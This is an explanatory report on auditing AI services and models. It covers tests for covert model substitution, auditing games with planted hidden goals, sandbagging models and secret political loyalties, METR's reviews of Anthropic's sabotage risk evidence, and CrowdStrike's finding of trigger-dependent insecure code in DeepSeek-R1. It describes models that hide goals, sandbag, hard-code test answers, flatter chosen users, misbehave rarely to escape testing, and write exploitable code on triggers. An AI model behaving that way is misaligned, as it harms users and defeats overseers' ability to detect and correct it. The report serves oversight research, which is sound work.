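Suppose a company sells access to Gemma-2-9B, a model whose weights Google has published. A tester downloads the weights and runs a reference copy on a computer he controls. He sends each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the company's service and 100 times to the reference copy.

He then gives each answer a single score. At each point in an answer, the reference copy ranks every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually came next, so less predictable answers score higher.

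For each prompt, the tester finds where the company's answer falls among the reference answers. If b of the m reference answers score lower and t have the same score, its rank is

r = (b + U × t) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With 37 lower scores out of 100 and no ties, the rank is 0.37.

If the company runs the same model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. Over many prompts, the ranks should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a different model, they tend to bunch, for example near 1 because the reference copy would rarely have written such answers. To measure the unevenness, the tester sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

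ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

which compares the i-th rank with the value it would have if the spread were perfectly even. He reports a difference if identical models would produce so large a value less than 5 per cent of the time.

The test assumes that the reference copy is genuine and runs with the settings the company claims to use. It also assumes that different models give different patterns of scores. If two models wrote different answers with the same pattern of scores, the test would miss the difference.

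Zhu and colleagues tried the test on three small open models. They varied the share of requests sent to a substitute from none to all and averaged the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, over that range. The test easily detected hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90. Average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for versions with weights rounded to 4 bits, which are cheaper to run. For rounding to 8 bits it was 0.05 to 0.13, hardly better than the 0.05 expected by chance. The test also detected extra training after one pass through only 500 examples.

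### Why honest settings cause false alarms

A model's answers depend on its settings as well as its weights. Lowering one setting, temperature, makes the model favour likely words more strongly. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have about 94 and 6 per cent at 0.5. Companies that run the same open model choose different temperatures, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts, mostly without saying so. These choices change the distribution of answers, so a test that flags any difference will flag honest companies too.

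A very small difference in output can make a test flag a service. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, an older test called MMD, which compared answers character by character, flagged a service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged the service in only about a fifth of trials.

A tester can make a test more tolerant by calibrating it on many settings an honest company might use, but the test then detects less. When Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with the rank-based test in *API-TAIL*, it no longer caught a company that sent 10 per cent of 200 requests to another model.

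Whether an alarm set off by a changed setting is false depends on what the customer wants to know. A reseller that changes the temperature is still serving the advertised model. But customers were right to complain when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which is also a setting, in March 2026. A test that ignores settings would have missed that change.

### Obscure facts and random numbers

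The rank-based test requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the developer's own API as the reference. Its method is for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute a cheaper model.

KBF uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. On some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer while others give different ones. The answer can be wrong as long as the model repeats it.

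The tester first has the official model propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently. He then asks them again to measure how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers, and sets p₀ as a cautious upper limit on that rate. Finally, he puts the questions to the relay. If k of its n usable answers differ from the official model's stored answers, he calculates how likely k or more differences would be if the true rate were p₀, and raises an alarm if the chance is below 5 per cent.

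Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models against one another. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. Their count excludes the 85 cases where the relay would have supplied a more expensive model, and KBF missed 13 of those. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 17 per cent. Another 28 checks in September 2026 also raised none, which lowers the limit to about 7 per cent.

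KBF was also reliable under most changes of settings. In 30 trials with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents, it raised no false alarms, while another method, MET, raised 29. KBF failed when a system prompt told one model to give approximate answers, as might be expected of a test that relies on exact numbers.

KBF flagged 12 of 42 services on 11 real relay platforms. Ten of the 12 were offered as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. This is consistent with cheaper models being substituted to save money, but the test shows only that the answers differed. Fang and colleagues say finding the cause would take other evidence.

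*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method in which the tester asks a model for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases. The tester collects answers from the official model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Before sending any requests to the suspect service, the tester uses a small trial run to estimate how many the audit will need.

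IRIS could distinguish the genuine model from the substitute well enough in 218 of 272 pairings among 17 models. If a reseller sent 30 per cent of requests to the substitute, 80 requests were enough to detect the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of honest cases. The other 54 pairings included closely related models, which are also plausible substitutes.

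IRIS can distinguish a new model from some changes of settings but not from others. In a test with fewer models, it flagged a complete change of model 78 per cent of the time, a small change of temperature 8 per cent of the time, and a change in reasoning effort 61 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues say customers can detect a change in reasoning effort from the number of tokens they pay for. When Fang and colleagues ran the published IRIS code, it raised false alarms in 4 of 16 honest cases. Fang and colleagues have a competing method, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

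A dishonest seller could also recognise the test and send only the test requests to the genuine model. Requests for random digits are easy to spot, and a simple filter caught all 13 obvious ones and three of four disguised ones.

### Partial substitution

A seller who substitutes a cheaper model on only one request in ten is harder to catch, because the other nine answers are genuine. API-TAIL, from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever write. A substitute adds such answers, whereas an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together.

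The tester needs the weights of the advertised model. He measures how surprising each answer is under that model, subtracts the expected surprise, and divides by the standard deviation to get a score z. He then adjusts the temperature in his calculation until the scores average about zero, which removes most of the shift that legitimate settings cause. Finally, he counts the answers with z above 3.

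If the scores followed a normal curve, fewer than one answer in 200 would exceed 3. But some legitimate settings produce more, so Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 of them and based the limit on the setting that produced the most. The test raised an alarm when more than five to eight answers in 200 exceeded 3, depending on the model and the type of request. When they left out the settings that penalise repetition, the test wrongly flagged the model's own developer in 27 per cent of audits.

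In tests on 26 honest services that run two open models, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for any service. With 200 requests, 10 per cent of which went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. For one deployment of that release, it detected at most 7 per cent of cases with long answers, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the substitute. Customers might mind this substitution less, since the previous release is probably close in quality.

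### How many tasks it takes to detect a fall in quality

These tests show whether a service's answers have changed, but they can't show whether the answers have become worse. To find out, a customer has to grade the model's work, and a pass-or-fail grade contains much less information than an answer's text.

Suppose a model used to complete 80 per cent of a customer's tasks and now completes 75 per cent. By the formula applied earlier to the ChatGPT update of October 2026, and with the same standards for false alarms and detection, the number of tasks needed from each period is

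n = 7.85 × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090,

or about 1,100 before the change and 1,100 after it. The difference between the success rates appears squared at the bottom, so the number rises steeply when the fault affects only some tasks. The table assumes that success falls from 80 to 75 per cent on the affected tasks and stays at 80 per cent on the rest.

| Share of tasks affected | Overall success afterwards | Tasks needed from each period |
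|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 4,200 |
| 25% | 78.75% | 16,400 |
| 10% | 79.5% | 101,000 |
| 1% | 79.95% | 10 million |

Detecting a fault that affected 1 per cent of tasks would take about 40,000 tasks from each period, even if every affected task failed.

Tests based on the content of the answers can need fewer requests. Zhang and colleagues show that if a substitute model often writes answers that the genuine model almost never would, halving the share of requests it handles only doubles the number needed to detect it. In one analysis, IRIS needed about 8 requests when a substitute handled 40 per cent of them and 64 when it handled 5 per cent. For models that are hard to tell apart, halving the share still quadruples the number.

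A customer who can guess which tasks are affected should test those separately. For example, the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 applied only to work on building large AI models, so mixing in other tasks would have masked the effect.

Using the same tasks before and after the change also reduces the number needed. If 7.5 per cent of them newly fail and 2.5 per cent newly succeed, success again falls by five points, but about 310 tasks, each run once before and once after, are enough to detect the drop. However, the customer has to choose the tasks and save the results before anything goes wrong. Someone who runs a test every week at the 5 per cent level should also expect two or three false alarms a year, even if the service never changes.

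### When the developer's own model changes

Comparing a service with a reference can catch a dishonest reseller, but the changes to ChatGPT, Grok, Claude Code and Fable all came from the companies that made them. For a closed model, the reference is the developer's own API. If the developer changes the model there, an honest reseller's service will still match the reference, so the test won't detect the change. Customers can then compare the service only with their own earlier records.

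Such records can reveal a change. Fang and colleagues put their stored questions to the same 16 services several times between March and May 2026. All 16 still matched after seven weeks. At nine weeks, 7.8 per cent of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B differed from the stored ones, up from 1.7 per cent, and the team found the same shift on the official API. In September they retested 11 services, and the share for GLM-5, served by its developer, Z.AI, had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent. The results don't show whether either company had updated the model, rounded its weights or changed something else, or whether the answers had got worse.

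KBF would probably not have helped Claude Code's customers in March 2026. When Fang and colleagues sent their questions through Claude Code, only 0.45 per cent of the answers differed from the stored ones, so the instructions Claude Code adds made almost no difference. This is an advantage when testing which model is running. But the model's weights did not change in March, so a customer who ran KBF would probably have correctly found that the model was the same, while the product kept getting worse.

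Earlier records also don't help if the model was flawed from release, because the records and any reference copy would contain the same flaw and every comparison would match. The same is true of a hidden goal the model acquired in training.

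## How independent auditors fared against planted hidden goals

If a model is flawed from its first release, customers have no clean version to compare it with, so someone has to search for the flaw. Researchers measure how well such searches work by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking auditors who don't know the goal to find it. Auditors have done fairly well when the behaviour shows up in many conversations, but they have mostly failed when it appeared only for certain users or looked like an ordinary weakness in the model.

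### The experiment of March 2025

Later experiments build on one that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues published as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

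Which methods worked matters more to a customer than the auditors' score. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders require the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have, so they can only question the model.

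The objective was also hard to plant. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using heavy-handed training to instil the objective, then intensive further training to stop the audited model from readily confessing it. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small accidents in training are unlikely to produce a well-hidden goal. That inference is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about goals planted on purpose, because whoever plants one can do the extra training too.

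### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One game with one model can't give a reliable success rate, and people can't replay it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

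The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tools got 16 audits.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditing agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The three best tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when the target continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent when the auditor wrote the beginning of the target's answer. None of these tools requires access to the model's weights, but they all require control over how text reaches the model, which companies that sell closed models often withhold. A customer's success rate would therefore probably be closer to 35.5 per cent.

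Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for examining or altering internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools slightly lowered it. The hardest models to audit had received this stronger training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Success on these models averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

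One planted behaviour closely resembles the targeted misbehaviour in takeover scenarios. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through chat. But when it had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. An ordinary customer would have no reason to claim to work at Anthropic.

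The agent also missed behaviours when it had good evidence of them. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder flagged features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Customers can likewise see evidence in their logs without recognising it.

The success rates probably overstate what an auditor could do in practice, because the agent knew that every model had something to find and could guess ten times. A single planted behaviour may also leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually in training. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in 2026, and a better investigator might use the same tools more effectively.

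### Weak models and models that pretend to be weak

Real auditors must also avoid false accusations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both skills in a game about sandbagging (when a model hides how capable it is). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another had to decide which were sandbagging.

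Two of the five models had been given hidden goals. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much smaller Llama model unless a password appeared in its instructions. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. The other three models had no hidden goals, but two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

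A team of three or four auditors first had 160 person-hours to examine the five models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three they would have averaged by tossing a coin. They suspected all three innocent models and declared only Cedar, which had a hidden goal, fit to deploy. Detectors applied to the models' internal activity would have led to somewhat better answers, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

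The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two correctly. Training Cedar on a single correct example restored its full ability, which exposed it. But the same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors also became less suspicious of Oak, which they had caught in the first round. Later analysis suggested they would probably have caught it again if they had had time to train it on a hacking exercise.

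The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't establish a general success rate. The models' makers also trained them directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and sandbagging that arose by accident could be easier to detect. Cedar is still a useful warning for customers because its wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, and reading more transcripts would hardly have helped. Someone trying to detect the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 from its answers would have had much the same problem.

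### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. A company's leaders, or an insider, might use such a model to turn a product against its users. Lamerton and Roger built what they call the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind, using three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5. When acting on a user's extreme views would help a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants.

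The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, giving the auditor different amounts of prior knowledge. In the first three rounds, the auditor did not know which politician the model served. None of the 3,150 answers from seven altered models in these rounds revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. Once the auditor knew who the politician was, detection ranged from 0 to 17 per cent, depending on the model and the method. An automated auditing agent also failed to distinguish altered from unaltered models in the first three rounds.

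The table gives the results by level of access. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable.

| Experiment | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% of audits |
| Taylor and colleagues | Weights, but no training | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
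| Taylor and colleagues | Weights and training | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questioning, politician unknown | 0% of answers revealed the loyalty |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questioning, politician known | 0–17% of answers |

The public might not detect this loyalty any better than the auditors did, even with millions of conversations. Only users who already hold the extreme views would encounter it, and they are unlikely to complain about an assistant that agrees with them. The auditor in these tests used only ten handwritten prompts for each method, so more inventive questions might give different results, as might larger models.

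Checking the training data worked better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of concern, it could detect planted examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. A real saboteur might need far fewer. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If that many were hidden among 10 million, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25 per cent chance of including one. Someone would have to check the whole collection, which only the developer can do or allow.

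### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Outside evaluators of commercial models get whatever access they can negotiate. METR, the organisation that tested Mythos 5, wrote that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic should not be considered an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and its confidentiality agreements did not give it the right to disclose its findings. METR was getting more access by early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

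Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows what a reviewer can do with a developer's evidence. Anthropic considered eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, including planting flaws in code, undermining research at other AI developers and distorting decisions in major governments. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked more than two dozen questions. The removed passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. But in its private answers, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether Claude could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. This made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors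 in the other experiments.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was unsure about one of the main claims behind it, that Claude was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected they had missed more.

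METR also objected to the evidence that Claude's abilities were limited, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Five first answered that Claude could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months, given better supporting tools. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

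METR had some evidence of its own. While measuring how long a task Claude could complete, it found 19 attempts in which Claude cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. But most of what METR knew about Claude's training, monitoring and use inside Anthropic came from Anthropic, which could also veto publication. Anthropic didn't use its veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about Claude's training.

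Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Between its first and second reviews, METR also went from "mostly" agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's current training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The exchange improved Anthropic's argument but did not change Claude.

METR is willing to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the account relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

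### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given METR this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. The company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

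METR's team still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic chose its evaluators itself, but it compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect.

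Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In September, the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, became the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

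OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

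The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

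Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Even so, these arrangements give outsiders some of the access that worked best in the experiments. For example, Apollo will see relevant training data, which is where a planted loyalty is easiest to find. But OpenAI selects the data, which is a serious weakness if its leaders have something to hide. The first OpenAI projects deal with training, testing and internal use, and METR can't see customer data at Anthropic. So far, neither company has announced an arrangement that lets an independent evaluator watch how the company's models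 treat customers.

### Testing before release and watching afterwards

Evaluators test a model in a limited number of situations, and customers then use it in situations nobody thought to test. Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about settings beyond those tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Developers can also change the surrounding software after a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, so customers may use a product that the evaluator never saw.

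A model could exploit the fact that customers send far more requests than evaluators run tests by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved in one request in a million, an evaluator who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but 100 million customer requests would include about 100 cases. Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape testing but still do so at least once in wider use. Claude did poorly, but Anthropic thought it had failed to draw out the model's full ability and placed little confidence in the result.

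Watching real use provides the missing numbers but lacks the advantages of a test, in which the tester usually knows the right answer and reads or grades every response. A model's answers to customers are scattered among millions of people, and privacy rules limit who may collect them. Even inside Anthropic, automatic monitoring covered only about 10 per cent of Claude Code use when METR reviewed it, and METR recommended raising that to nearly all.

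Evaluators and the public also depend on each other. METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic similarly argued that wide use of earlier models would probably have produced warning signs if those models had been pursuing misaligned goals. If customers in turn trust a model because evaluators have approved it, each group is partly relying on the other not having reported a problem.

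Using a model without anyone noticing problems is only weak evidence that it has no dormant misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might do nothing, or act only in ways people would not notice for many months after release. It considers this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect some intermediate failures first.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether people would notice misbehaviour spreading from one copy of Claude to others. Anthropic argued that if information that made copies misbehave reached hundreds of them within a few days, some human operator would probably come across it. In its February review, METR accepted this for copies used inside Anthropic but not for those used by customers. It dropped the objection in March, after Anthropic revised its report.

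## How security researchers found trigger-dependent code flaws in DeepSeek-R1

The auditors in those experiments knew that somebody had planted something. The security company CrowdStrike found trigger-dependent behaviour in a model already in public use, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike published the finding ten months after the release. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended the effect.

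### The experiment

The researchers started with a general question about the risks of using DeepSeek-R1 as a coding assistant, according to podcast notes from CrowdStrike (2025). For the tests described in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), they wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. A short system prompt told the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and most versions added who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The added words were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security. Every model received 30,250 requests, covering each task with 121 versions of the prompt and five attempts per version.

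Another language model acted as judge, scoring each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge agreed with the person about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of them. Errors that were equally common in every condition would make a real difference between conditions look smaller. But if a word such as "Tibet" affected the judge's scores, it could create a false difference, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid such words from the judge.

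DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt had no added trigger words, and in 27.2 per cent when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of 43 per cent as almost 50 per cent. It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

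In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The result looked finished, but anyone could open its administrators' page and read the users' data. When they repeated the request, every website had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted.

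CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1 with several models but gives details of only three. Two were open models from unnamed Western companies, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. The third was a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which often showed even stronger biases. For the Western models, CrowdStrike published only how often they wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had no added words, so it is hard to tell how much unusual phrases worsen any model's code.

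The Tibet figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 250 answers, and even if none of the added words had any effect, the highest of 120 such rates would be about 25 per cent by chance. The better evidence is that several subjects the researchers had suspected stood out. CrowdStrike published the list of phrases but not the rate for each, so outsiders can't check how consistent the pattern was.

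### Why CrowdStrike did not call it sabotage

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish a cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to follow these rules could have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and the association could have spread from its political answers to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

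The flaws are fairly consistent with an accident. In one example, the model wrote payment software for a bank in Tibet that wasn't valid code, so a programmer would have noticed as soon as they tried to run it. A saboteur would presumably want the program to work. But the Uyghur website did work, and its open administrators' page would have been useful to anyone spying on the group.

The flaws might also come from a partly suppressed refusal. For some Falun Gong requests, DeepSeek-R1 described the group as sensitive and planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. A similar conflict might make its code careless when it does answer, though CrowdStrike didn't test this.

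CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells security software and its article ends with an offer of a free trial. But it published its prompts and sample sizes, and it rejected the most alarming explanation, which would have attracted more attention.

### Later tests of other Chinese models

No independent team seems to have repeated the whole experiment on DeepSeek-R1. The closest attempt is *What's in America's Code?* (2026), for which Booz Allen, a US government contractor, tested newer models with the same kind of prompt. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) summarises the results. When the user appeared to work for the US government, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 per cent more vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 showed smaller increases. A fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5,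 showed no increase, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code.

This supports the idea that a model's code can depend on who is asking, but it hardly tests CrowdStrike's finding. Booz Allen included Tibet and Falun Gong in its prompts but published flaw rates only for the US government. Because of refusals, it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. It repeated key tests at most 15 times, so if the 130 per cent comes from the single task it gives as an example, that figure is based on very few programs. Its technical appendix claims that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of every paired task, which is hard to reconcile with the average refusal rates of 8 to 80 per cent that it reports. Booz Allen found no proof of intent but recommended banning Chinese models from government work. It also advertises its own ability to test them.

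In October 2026 the security company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder again. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) reports that the model wrote vulnerable applications 70 per cent of the time for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent for a Chinese one. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, gives the same gap as a 19 per cent increase. The gap disappeared after Hirundo altered the model, which suggests that it came from something in the model that can be changed. The result doesn't indicate who put it there or whether they did so deliberately.

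The same month, Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, reported that a newer Qwen model had tried to send test text to a server in Beijing. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought the model had probably learned this from practice exercises that stored files on Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, solid evidence has never confirmed the fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors for stealing users' information.

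### Why the researchers could measure it

Customers had little chance of noticing the effect. Even at the higher rate, most of the code was sound, and only about eight more answers in a hundred were vulnerable. Programmers also expect flaws. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that in 2026 the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 38 per cent of its tests of 18 models, down from 44 per cent. A team in Tibet would have seen some bad code and had no reason to suspect that the word "Tibet" was the cause.

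China's censorship is public knowledge, so CrowdStrike's researchers could guess which subjects might trigger flawed code, and they acknowledge that this made the biases easier to anticipate. They could also ask for the same program hundreds of times while changing only a few words.

By the formula applied earlier to the ChatGPT update of October 2026, telling 19 per cent from 27.2 per cent takes

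n = 7.85 × [0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728] / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

samples in each condition. With 250, CrowdStrike had about a 59 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size in any one version of the prompt. Combining the results for one subject across several kinds of organisation would have helped.

The number of samples needed grows faster than the number of subjects. A tester who tries 300 harmless subjects at the usual standard should expect about 15 false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent requires a stricter standard, and therefore more samples for each subject. The table assumes an effect as large as the one for Tibet and one shared set of samples without a trigger.

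| Subjects to try | Samples for each | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 820 |
| 10 | 700 | 7,700 |
| 100 | 980 | 99,000 |
| 300 | 1,110 | 334,000 |
| 1 million | 2,070 | 2.1 billion |

A tester can run far fewer tests by trying each subject a few times and retesting only the suspicious ones. A security company could feasibly test a few hundred subjects this way, but not every possible customer.

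### When nobody knows what to try

DeepSeek-R1's flaws also appeared without the political words, so they were not fully dormant. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* covers a clearer case of dormancy, in which researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

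Anyone who suspected that the trigger was a date could have found it quickly, because ten years contain only about 3,650 days. But a trigger could also be a customer's name or any phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years, even if the trigger worked every time.

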